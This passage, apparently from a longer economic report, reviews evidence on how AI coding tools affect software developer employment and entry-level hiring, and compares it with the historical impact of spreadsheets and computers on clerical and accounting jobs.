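Comparing adopters with non-adopters at a single moment is an unreliable way to measure AI's effect. Platform Engineering reports that teams with high AI use merge about twice as many pull requests, yet the Harvard study, with data from the same provider, puts the effect of agents at 23% to 36%. Some of the difference arises because heavy users gain more than the average engineer, but much of it is probably because busy teams adopt AI sooner. At the company with the mandate, early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted AI.

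Comparing each company or developer with its own past, before and after adoption, removes differences that stay constant. It doesn't remove the effect of other changes that happen at the same time as adoption. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, for example, the number of programming languages developers worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, in the month they first used Claude Code. The agent may have made the new languages possible, or developers may have installed it because they had just decided to build something in a language they didn't know. Flat output before adoption doesn't rule out the second explanation, and the study treats its results as associations.

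Chen and Stratton argue that company adoption dates are less of a problem because buying software involves security checks, legal approval and a pilot, which take longer at some companies for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible for a delay of a few months, but less so for the decision to start buying, which a company might make because it's about to expand or because it wants to cut staff. In the first case the method would hide job losses caused by AI, and in the second it would attribute job losses to AI that had another cause.

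A stronger design would use dates that the companies didn't choose. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) follows 5,414 multinational companies through the rollout of GitHub Copilot and compares those that came up for a review earlier in the sales cycle with those reviewed later. A year after the review, the first group was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot. Estimating Copilot's effect on jobs requires dividing the difference in jobs between the groups by this difference in adoption, as in the trials at Microsoft and the two other companies. Here that multiplies both the estimate and its statistical noise by five, so a study like this needs thousands of companies.

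Even a perfect comparison of companies can't measure the effect on the whole occupation. If a company that uses agents wins customers from one that doesn't, the first may hire five engineers and the second dismiss five. The comparison would show job growth at the company using agents, even though total employment hadn't changed. Comparisons also get harder as adoption spreads, because fewer non-users remain. At the company with the mandate, only 36 developers were still working without AI after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

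### Rewriting a program that already exists

Some reports from 2026 describe much larger output. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude converted Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the conversion took 11 days under one engineer's supervision. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work and thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line.

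Bun's conversion produced nearly 49,000 lines a day, as many as about 800 pull requests of median size at the company with the mandate. Reading one day's output at 500 lines an hour would take almost a hundred hours, so one supervisor can't have reviewed it in the usual way.

A rewrite depends less on that kind of review because the old program already specifies what the new one should do. An insurer replacing its payroll system can run last year's payroll through both versions and compare the results, and the tests written for the old version often still apply. A new feature that lets customers split a payment has no earlier version to compare with, and someone must decide what happens when one half of the payment fails. Rewrites are therefore close to ideal work for agents, which do best where a program can check the answer.

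The comparison only catches differences on inputs that somebody tries, and customers may rely on undocumented quirks of the old program. Case reports also tend to come from people whose project worked, so they are weak evidence of how often such rewrites fail.

Large rewrites are also a poor guide to ordinary output. GitHub's 800,000 lines would dominate any count of code, but a rewrite may give customers few new features, and in Jira it could appear as a single finished epic. The year or two of a team's work that AI saved measures lost jobs only if GitHub would otherwise have paid people to do it. Many companies put off rewrites for years because they cost too much, and for them a cheap rewrite is extra work that they weren't going to hire engineers to do.

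## What employment and hiring data show

Comparisons between companies can't show what happens to an occupation as a whole. Payroll records and official surveys cover millions of people across many employers. They count jobs rather than tasks, but they rarely record who uses AI. Researchers therefore compare occupations with high and low exposure scores, and any other difference between the two groups can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

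### Young workers in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for American firms with more than 26 million employees. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million of those employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, including only full-time staff at firms that appear in every month. They ranked occupations by the middle score from the 2023 GPT-4 ratings, divided them into fifths, and measured employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

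The study found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19% is the exposed group's shortfall relative to the other young workers. If each group had started with 100 workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110. Nearly half of the shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed group.

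Press reports on earlier versions put the shortfall at 13% and later 16%. Those figures were regression estimates that adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so they aren't comparable with the new figure. On the simpler measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has since grown to 19%.

Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its late-2022 peak and July 2025, according to the study's first version, from August 2025. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reviewed the same records and found that employment of older developers stayed fairly stable or kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) includes home health aides as a contrast, since models can do little of their work. By October 2026 the youngest aides had gained more jobs than any other age group.

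The number of young developers can fall without anyone losing a job. A firm with forty developers spread evenly over the ages 22 to 25 loses about ten of them from the age group every year because they turn 26. If it hires four replacements instead of ten, the group shrinks by 15% that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed for all ages. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The two groups differ in hiring, and that gap opened after 2022.

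Employment growth also varied with how people used Claude. Using Anthropic's usage records, the researchers compared occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude (automating use) with occupations where they mostly work on tasks with it (assisting use). For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use. This difference shrank steadily with age. Assisting use had no clear relationship with growth for young workers and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

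The researchers call these results descriptive and say they haven't estimated what AI caused. They found much the same gap after leaving out all computer occupations, which helps rule out a slump confined to technology companies as the explanation. But it also makes the 19% a poor estimate for programmers in particular, and it fits the AI explanation a little poorly. Models are much better at programming than at most office work, so one might have expected the gap to narrow when programmers were excluded.

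### How far the payroll results carry over

Employment trends in exposed occupations already differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work suffered less in the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

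The pattern is also much weaker in national surveys. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, a gap within the margin of error. In the payroll records, the gap over a comparable period is 13.2 points. The Census Bureau changed its population weights in 2024, which explains a little of the difference. Without the weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points.

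This disagreement matters less for software because the survey and the payroll records agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 21 and 23 points respectively. About half of software developers work in computer systems design, software publishing or finance, which belong to those sectors. The disagreement comes mostly from education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs gained ground in the survey but lost it in the payroll records.

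The ADP sample includes only firms that appear in every month, so all of them have survived for more than five years, and their employment grew about twice as fast as the country's. Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of workers, and the researchers filled in many of them from each person's earlier or later records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with the filled-in titles and by 8% without them, so a third of the larger decline depends on how the missing titles are handled.

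### Coders in the Federal Reserve study

Crane and Soto studied coders of all ages, not only the youngest. They defined coders as everyone in occupations where O*NET rates programming as important enough, plus software developers, whom they added by hand. This group had about 5.7 million people in late 2022. Using the monthly household survey, they tested whether growth in the number of coders changed after November 2022.

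Growth in coder employment slowed from about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release to about 1% a year since. But coders are concentrated in certain industries, and about a third of them work for contractors that design computer systems for other businesses. If those contractors had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, growth would have slowed anyway.

To allow for this, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. If a bank has 1,000 staff, 50 of them coders, and the rest of its workforce grows by 10%, it should then have 55 coders. If it has 52, the shortfall suggests that something affected coders specifically. Across all industries, coder growth has been about 3 percentage points a year lower since ChatGPT's release than this calculation predicts from earlier years. The estimate is similar without the pandemic months.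 In a test on the occupations that use Claude least, growth changed little in most versions.

Losing 3 points of growth a year for three years comes to roughly 500,000 jobs that might otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto caution that this does not mean AI destroyed half a million jobs, since many of these people would have found work in other occupations, some of it programming under a different title. They also point out that coder employment is still growing.

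Their estimate is less certain than its standard error of 0.6 points suggests. When they made the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results lost statistical significance. A formal test dated the change in trend to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but the gap became visible only in mid-2024.

The same study's figures from the much larger monthly survey of employers also fit poorly with the industry control. In the industries that employ the most coders, total employment grew by 4.7% a year from February 2020 to October 2022 and has since shrunk by 1% a year. Coder employment in roughly the same industries grew by about 6% a year in the first period and has been about flat since. On those figures, coders have done no worse than their colleagues, and the industries' slowdown could explain most of the slowdown in coder employment there. The comparison is rough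 because the two surveys sort people and industries differently. But the control is supposed to remove the effect of such a slowdown, so the 3 points could be too high.

### Studies that find little or nothing

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, about their chatbot use and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. The American studies lack data on who used chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average changes larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time.

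That is strong evidence against large early effects on people who already had jobs. But the data end in 2024, before coding agents spread, and a company can also respond by advertising fewer jobs, which does not affect its current employees.

In a 2025 study for the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, Martha Gimbel and colleagues measured how much the mix of occupations in the American workforce had changed. Their measure is the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If 5% of workers were clerks and 5% coders, and the shares became 4% and 6%, the measure would be 1%. The mix has changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread, but the faster change began before the release. The share of workers in highly exposed occupations has stayed steady.

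*AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, found no rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Displaced workers who quickly moved into safer occupations might not appear in unemployment figures, so EIG also tested whether exposed workers were more likely to be in a different or less exposed occupation a year later. In the payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in moves between exposure groups, so such moves can't explain the gap they report.

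These results conflict with the payroll study less than their titles suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 are under a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is about 1% of all employment, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. These results are much harder to reconcile with large job losses among experienced programmers.

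### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

Several other things happened to the American economy in 2022. Each should have left its own pattern in the data, so the best test is to ask what that pattern would be. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recalculated the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers after adjusting for some of the alternatives:

| Adjusted for | Gap for ages 22 to 25, November 2022 to June 2026 |
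|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not clearly different from zero |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Higher rates should hurt occupations that depend on borrowing, affect workers of most ages, and do less damage once they fall. Construction fits that description far better than office work, and occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates than others. The gap for young workers also kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that rates affect employment overall but not that they explain the drop in entry-level hiring. Their measure of rate sensitivity uses data from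 before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how much software start-ups depend on low interest rates.

Overhiring in 2020 and 2021 explains a good deal of the early slowdown, but it explains the later years less well. If it were the only cause, employment should fall back to its old trend and then stop falling. Crane and Soto found that total employment in coder-heavy industries is right where its growth before the pandemic would put it. But exposed young workers had returned to their earlier relative position by late 2022 and then kept losing ground for more than three years.

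From 2022, American companies had to spread the tax deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years. That should have reduced hiring of developers of all ages, and the effect should have eased after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. In the payroll data, the gap has kept widening since then. Crane and Soto found mixed evidence that the 2022 change reduced research spending at all, and they found a slowdown of about 3 points in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less.

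**Outsourcing and remote work.** Jobs that people can do from home are easier to move abroad, but outsourcing wouldn't explain why young bank tellers, receptionists and others in exposed jobs that must be done on site also lost ground. This comparison is weak evidence about developers, almost all of whom can work remotely. American payroll records also can't show whether an employer filled a junior developer's job in another country. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappears after allowing for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that the link remained.

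Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations. Something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. The adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, because models are good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are almost no graduate jobs with low exposure to compare with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as a range, which seems right. Most readers will have seen only the unadjusted figure, which is the upper end.

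If AI is causing young workers in exposed jobs to fall behind, the gap should grow as models improve, and it has. The gap should also be larger where people use AI more, and employment of exposed young workers fell most sharply in the states with the most Claude use per worker. The timing fits less well, because these workers began to fall behind in 2023, when the best model solved about 2% of the problems on SWE-bench. Crane and Soto suggest that employers may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI's effects, in which case the early decline reflects managers' expectations rather than what AI could do at the time.

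The end of the pandemic boom probably caused most of the fall in developer hiring in 2022 and 2023. AI has probably contributed more since then, mainly by reducing openings for beginners.

### Job advertisements and pay

Software developer advertisements on Indeed, a job site, fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. They were mostly flat from 2024 and had edged up by early 2026, according to Crane and Soto. Almost all of the fall came before coding agents worked well, and advertisements stopped falling as the agents improved. Advertisements are an unreliable guide to hiring, though, because AI makes them easy to write and some employers now post jobs they have little intention of filling. The total also combines openings for beginners with openings for people with ten years' experience, so it could stay flat while one replaced the other.

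Pay has changed much less than employment. The median software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to BLS. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth more than $214,670. The range is wide partly because the occupation includes both new graduates and engineers with twenty years of experience. BLS doesn't publish these figures by experience, so they can't show whether the pay gap between the two groups is growing.

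In the payroll records, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT came out, though the difference had shrunk by mid-2026. This may only reflect a change in which young developers are employed. If a company usually hires five graduates at $80,000 and five at $120,000, and this year it hires only the five at $120,000, average starting pay rises from $100,000 to $120,000 although nobody got a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this possibility, as well as the opposite one that fewer young developers were available. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

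Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average pay around 2022 either. Computer programmers have done worse than coders overall. Their median pay rose less than 1%, from $99,700 in May 2023 to $100,390 in May 2025, while prices rose considerably faster. Autor and Thompson's theory would predict this if machines took over the expert part of the job, but two numbers are weak evidence. Companies have also been moving skilled programming to people with the developer title for years, which may have held down programmers' median pay.

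### The official projections

BLS projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead and now revises the figures every year. The last three rounds show how its view of programming has changed:

| Decade | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2033 | +17.9% | −9.6% |
| 2024 to 2034 | +15.8% | −6% |
| 2025 to 2035 | +10.2% | −7.3% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects 1.89 million developer jobs in 2035. Its previous projections implied about 1.96 million in 2034, so the new figure is about 70,000 lower even though it is for a year later.

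The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of computer programmers would fall from 139,400 in 2023 to about 126,000 in 2033, but it had already fallen to 110,800 by 2025. Some of that drop may be noise or a change of job titles, as the occupation is small and easily confused with software development. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that the household survey's count was at its lowest since 1980. But most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT.

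Both sets of projections describe what would happen to developer employment if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. BLS assumes that productivity and technology will advance at about their historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in the final year. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projected employment would not change. The method could account for gains that differed between industries, but BLS has no data on how large they would be and chose not to guess. The time horizons of AI models are doubling every few months, so the assumption of a historical pace already looks doubtful.

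### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some companies have said that AI let them cut staff. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, arguing that AI tools let much smaller teams do more. In April Snap, which owns Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of its staff, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, also cited AI.

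Critics reply that these companies had other reasons to cut jobs. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees in 2019 and about 13,000 in 2023, so even after the cut it was larger than before the pandemic. Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. Companies also have a motive to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors tend to prefer a chief executive who is ahead on AI to one who hired too many people.

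Layoff announcements can also mention AI without claiming that it replaced anyone. When Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, cut 1,800 jobs in July 2024, it said it was shifting money towards AI products and planned to hire about as many people with different skills, mostly in engineering, product and customer-facing roles.

New York employers must notify the state before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if the cause is technological innovation or automation. Companies that tick it are asked to name the technology, such as AI or robots. By early 2026, none of the companies that had filed notices had ticked the box. They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, whose executives had talked publicly about needing fewer people because of AI.

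The empty boxes could mean that AI has caused almost no mass layoffs in New York, or that lawyers advise against ticking a box that might bring bad publicity or awkward questions from staff. A company that cut staff to pay for data centres could also honestly leave the box blank, because spending on AI, not automation, caused the layoffs. Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in announcements and to leave it off the forms, so neither source is good evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced.

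State records of unemployment claims depend less on what employers choose to say. In a 2026 study of California's records, Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations. The payroll study, by contrast, found no rise in departures, though California has far more technology companies than most states.

Even if companies filled out layoff forms honestly, the forms would miss the effect that the payroll data show most clearly, which is a drop in entry-level hiring. A company that usually hires thirty graduate developers each autumn but hires ten this year has laid nobody off, so it has nothing to report.

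## What spreadsheets and earlier computers did to clerical work

The payroll and survey data on programmers cover less than four years since ChatGPT came out, but computers have been changing office work since the 1950s, long enough to compare what people expected with what happened. Writers who expect AI to create more programming jobs than it destroys often point to the electronic spreadsheet. The usual story is that spreadsheets eliminated bookkeeping jobs but created even more jobs for accountants.

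### From ledger paper to VisiCalc

A spreadsheet used to be a sheet of ledger paper ruled into rows and columns. A shop's plan for the coming year might have had a column for each month and rows for sales, rent, wages, loan interest, total costs, profit and cash in the bank. If the bank raised its interest rate, four rows (interest, total costs, profit and cash) changed in all twelve months. Someone had to rub out 48 figures, work them out again on a calculator and have a colleague check them.

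Dan Bricklin, a Harvard business student who had worked as a programmer, thought of putting the grid on a computer screen in 1978. He and his friend Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, which went on sale on 17 October 1979, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. A cell in VisiCalc could hold a formula as well as a number, so when the user changed a number such as an interest rate, the program recalculated everything that depended on it. Lotus 1-2-3 overtook VisiCalc within a few years, and by 1988 Microsoft Excel was among the programs challenging Lotus.

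For *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (1984), the journalist Steven Levy interviewed early spreadsheet users. Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, used to redo a whole sheet by hand whenever a client asked what would happen at an interest rate of 18% instead of 15%, and an employee would check the figures. Jackson told Levy that with a spreadsheet, twenty hours of work took him 15 minutes. That is 80 times as fast, but it is one man's recollection of one kind of job, and most of the people Levy met were enthusiasts.

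Much of the time saved went into more calculation. Companies that had updated their figures every quarter began to do it weekly or daily. Allen Sneider, a partner at a Boston accounting firm, built a model of an artificial-turf factory for a client who was thinking of buying it for $12 million. The client could test a different mortgage rate, wage or production line in moments. Frankston told Levy that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to run the numbers. Some of this extra work was probably what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because they have become quick. An insurance executive admitted to Levy that he spent countless hours polishing his models, long after it had stopped being useful.

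Mistakes also became easier to make on a large scale. Levy mentions a Texas oil and gas company that fired several executives in 1984 after spreadsheet errors contributed to a loss of millions of dollars on an acquisition.

### Bookkeepers down, accountants up

*Planet Money*, a programme on the American public radio network NPR, popularised the claim about jobs. Levy's article inspired the episode, according to APR's *Episode 606 Spreadsheets*. In a February 2015 transcript published by WFAE (2015), the presenters say that spreadsheets replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but that the number of accountants rose because people asked them to do more. The economics writer Tim Harford repeated the programme's figures for the BBC, saying that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. In a newspaper column quoted in Memex's *So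 is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, he gives the period as the 35 years after VisiCalc.

Writers still compare AI with spreadsheets. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026) summarises a February 2026 argument by Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal* that fears of AI destroying jobs lack evidence, since software employment is at a record high. According to a passage reprinted by Free Market Alternative (2026), the number of bookkeepers began to fall when spreadsheets were introduced in the early 1980s, but accountants and financial analysts gained more jobs than bookkeepers lost.

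This can be tested against official figures. The counts for 1983 and 2000 come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2001), the 2024 count of bookkeepers from Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks*, and the 2025 figures from BLS. Data USA uses a different household survey from the other sources, so changes calculated from its figure are approximate.

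| | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Accountants and auditors | Everyone in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1,970,000 | 1,105,000 | 100.8 million |
| 2000 | 1,719,000 | 1,592,000 | 135.2 million |
| 2024 or 2025 | 1,172,000 | 1,766,000 | 163.5 million |
| Change, 1983 to 2000 | −251,000 | +487,000 | +34% |
| Change, 1983 to 2024 or 2025 | −798,000 | +661,000 | +62% |

Up to 2000, accounting gained nearly two jobs for every bookkeeping job lost. By the mid-2020s, bookkeepers had lost more jobs than accountants had gained. *Planet Money*'s figures, which stop between those dates, are plausible for the period they cover but misleading as a final result.

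The comparison also does not account for growth in the workforce. Employment of accountants grew by 60% between 1983 and 2025, slightly less than total employment, so accountants are no larger a share of American workers than they were in 1983. If the number of bookkeepers had grown as fast as total employment, there would now be about 3.2 million, two million more than there are.

The timing of the decline in bookkeeping jobs doesn't fit the rapid spread of spreadsheets in the early 1980s either. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) gives a figure of about 1.8 million bookkeepers in 1980, and the 1983 survey found 1.97 million. Some of that rise may come from comparing two sources, but the figures show no collapse. The steepest fall came two decades later, when the number of full-time bookkeepers dropped from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 657,000 in 2019, according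 to FRED. It recovered to 890,000 in 2025, though a 2020 change in BLS occupational codes may explain part of the recovery.

The late fall in bookkeeping jobs makes sense because bookkeepers spent most of their day recording transactions, which a spreadsheet does not do by itself. Accounting software does this, posting each invoice to the right accounts and producing the balance sheet. Small firms adopted it in the 1990s and 2000s, and later versions copied transactions directly from the bank. Spreadsheets probably caused only a small part of the job losses among bookkeepers.

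### Changing job titles

Statisticians reclassify occupations every decade or so. The household survey counted 551,000 typists in 2000, but that year's census, which used a newer list of occupations, counted 189,000 "word processors and typists". Joining the two series would therefore show a false loss of 362,000 jobs.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data* sorts the 1990 and 2000 censuses into the same categories. By this measure, the number of bookkeeping clerks in the labour force fell by 2.0% over the 1990s, while the number of accountants rose by 18.4% and the whole labour force grew by 11.5%. Bookkeepers still decline and accountants still increase under a consistent definition, but the fall in bookkeepers becomes very small. For 2000, the two sources agree closely on bookkeepers but differ by about 170,000 on accountants,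 a third of the total gain in accountants since 1983.

Job titles also change while the work stays much the same. *Predicting AI job exposure*, by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, mentions the "billing, posting and calculating machine operator", a title that entered the statistics and later vanished. Evans suggests that some of these people started and ended as stock clerks. Accountants kept their title, but their work is quite different from what it was in 1970.

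New rules also created work for accountants. Evans notes a one-off surge in hiring of certified public accountants after regulations changed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, made American companies document and test their financial controls. The number of full-time accountants rose by about 100,000 from 2003 to 2006, according to FRED. Those jobs can't be credited to spreadsheets, although spreadsheets probably made the new rules cheaper to follow.

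### Did bookkeepers become accountants?

Job counts don't show whether bookkeepers became accountants, because they don't track individual workers. The counts would show the same rise in accountants and fall in bookkeepers whether every new accountant had once been a bookkeeper or none had.

Employment statistics for women suggest, but do not prove, that bookkeepers moved directly into accounting. Women held 91% of bookkeeping jobs in 1983, and their share of accounting jobs rose from 39% that year to 57% in 2000. Multiplying the shares by total jobs gives an increase of about 475,000 women accountants and 12,000 men. Over the same years, the number of women in bookkeeping fell by about 208,000.

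Most bookkeepers probably didn't become accountants, because accounting jobs usually require a degree and most bookkeepers didn't have one. More likely, young women who might once have become bookkeepers went to college and became accountants instead, while older bookkeepers stayed in their jobs or stopped working. The average bookkeeper in 2024 was 49, according to Data USA, as one would expect if the occupation shrinks mainly by hiring few beginners. Young programmers may be at the start of something similar, given the drop in junior hiring.

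Better evidence on individuals comes from an older case. Between the 1920s and the 1940s, AT&T replaced most of its local telephone operators with automatic exchanges. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross followed operators from one census to the next. Ten years after an exchange went automatic, its former operators were less likely to have a job, and those who did were often in lower-paid ones. Young women who entered the labour market later found work at about the usual rate, because offices and restaurants hired them instead. Employment figures for young women as a whole would therefore not have shown the harm to the former operators.

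### Later software and the demand for accountants

Accountants' share of the labour force has also fallen, from 1.28% in the 2000 census to 1.05% in BLS figures for 2025. The two surveys differ somewhat, but both counted about 1.8 million accountants, while the labour force grew by 24%.

Many companies describe the decline in accountants as a shortage. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a loss of 340,000 accountants in five years and the lowest number of candidates for the professional exam since 2006. It suggests that software which saves accountants time may be part of the cause, because students notice the weaker demand for accountants and choose other careers.

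Pay data give some support to this reading. If students had lost interest in accounting for reasons unrelated to demand, employers would have had to raise pay to attract them. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter find that the share of American business graduates who majored in accounting fell from 22% in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while the share who majored in finance rose from 10% to 16%. But as accounting lost students in the 2010s, its graduates' median pay, already about $5,000 below that of finance graduates, fell further behind. A boom in finance could also have widened the gap, so this evidence suggests that demand for accountants weakened but doesn't prove that software was the cause.

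Recent AI fits the same pattern, with small effects so far. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the Accounting Profession* reports that companies that invest in AI for accounting advertise fewer traditional accounting jobs and more jobs automating the work, though AI roles make up less than 3% of advertisements in each area of accounting. Murray (2025) reports that Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie found that accountants who use generative AI serve more clients and close the books faster. The effect on the number of accountants depends on how many more clients want one.

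Other financial jobs did better. The number of financial managers, for example, rose from 357,000 in 1983 to 784,000 in 2000 and about 1.4 million in 2025. Easier analysis may have helped create these jobs, though companies may also have given the title of manager to more people. Financial managers are better evidence than accountants for the optimistic story about spreadsheets.

### Clerical employment since 1950

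Clerical workers include secretaries, typists, postal clerks and receptionists as well as bookkeepers. The share of American employment in office and administrative jobs grew from less than 12% in 1950 to about 17% in 1980, and had fallen back to its 1950s level by 2019, according to *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (NBER, 2022). Hunt and Hunt's figure for 1980 is higher, at 19.6%, mostly because they used an older definition that included cashiers.

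For the first thirty years of business computing, clerical work grew faster than the rest of the economy. Hunt and Hunt split the roughly 4 million clerical jobs added between 1972 and 1982 into three parts. About 3 million came from general economic growth, and another 600,000 from the growth of industries that employ many clerks, such as finance. At most 450,000 came from employers using more clerks for the same amount of business. Displacement by computers would have reduced only that last part, which was still positive. Finance, the heaviest user of computers, did need fewer clerks for a given amount of business, but it grew so fast that it still hired more of them.

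The mix of clerical jobs changed a great deal after 1980, before total clerical employment began to fall. Between 1983 and 2000 the United States lost 1.5 million jobs for secretaries, stenographers and typists. It gained 1.1 million for investigators and adjusters, who handle work such as insurance claims and overdue bills, and 900,000 for receptionists and other information clerks. The jobs that grew involved talking to people, which computers of the time couldn't do. Language models can do some of it, and customer service representatives rank second on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure.

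The economists Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe studied how office software changed the jobs that remained, using the kinds of software mentioned in 8 million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When employers began asking applicants for office jobs to know a new kind of software, they also asked for more education, that year and in the two years after. Their advertisements also listed a wider range of tasks, including research and management. In areas that adopted more software, office support jobs became scarcer, but overall employment and wages rose modestly. College-educated women in office support earned about 3% more on average, while demand for office workers without degrees fell.

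Employers might have asked for more education even without new software. The first advertisements date from just before the financial crisis and the next from 2010, when nearly one in ten American workers was unemployed and employers could be choosy. But the finding that pay rose for some office workers while the number of jobs fell is consistent with Autor and Thompson's results for accounting clerks.

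### One bank, two floors

How a company organises work matters as much as the software it uses. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) follows a large American bank in the 1990s as it began to process digital images of cheques instead of paper. Clerks on the lower floor typed in the amount written on each cheque until software that could read handwriting took over much of the typing. The bank then needed fewer people with only a high-school education.

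On the upper floor, clerks dealt with exceptions, such as overdrawn accounts and customers' requests to stop cheques. Each clerk had handled one type of exception, partly because a paper cheque can be on only one desk at a time. With images of the cheques, the bank could let one clerk handle all the exceptions on a customer's account. The jobs became broader and needed more skill. The bank could have kept the old division of work with the new system, so the better jobs resulted from management's choice as well as the technology.

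Bank tellers are the best-known case of demand saving an occupation. In earlier work, Bessen found that cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in cities, and tellers spent more of their time selling services to customers. However, the total number of tellers fell by 16% in the 1990s according to the census, and by 10% between 1983 and 2000 according to the household survey. Cash machines did only part of a teller's job. Since about 2010, customers have moved to banking by phone, which removed their reason to visit a branch, and the number of tellers has fallen much further.

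### A forecast from 1986 and another from 2013

By the mid-1980s, many people thought that word processors and personal computers would soon eliminate office jobs. Clerical employment had fallen in 1982, during a deep recession, for the first time in about 25 years. The economists Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt reviewed the evidence for a government commission and found "no persuasive evidence" of a significant decline to come. They found it very hard to believe that clerical jobs could grow much more slowly than other jobs over the next decade.

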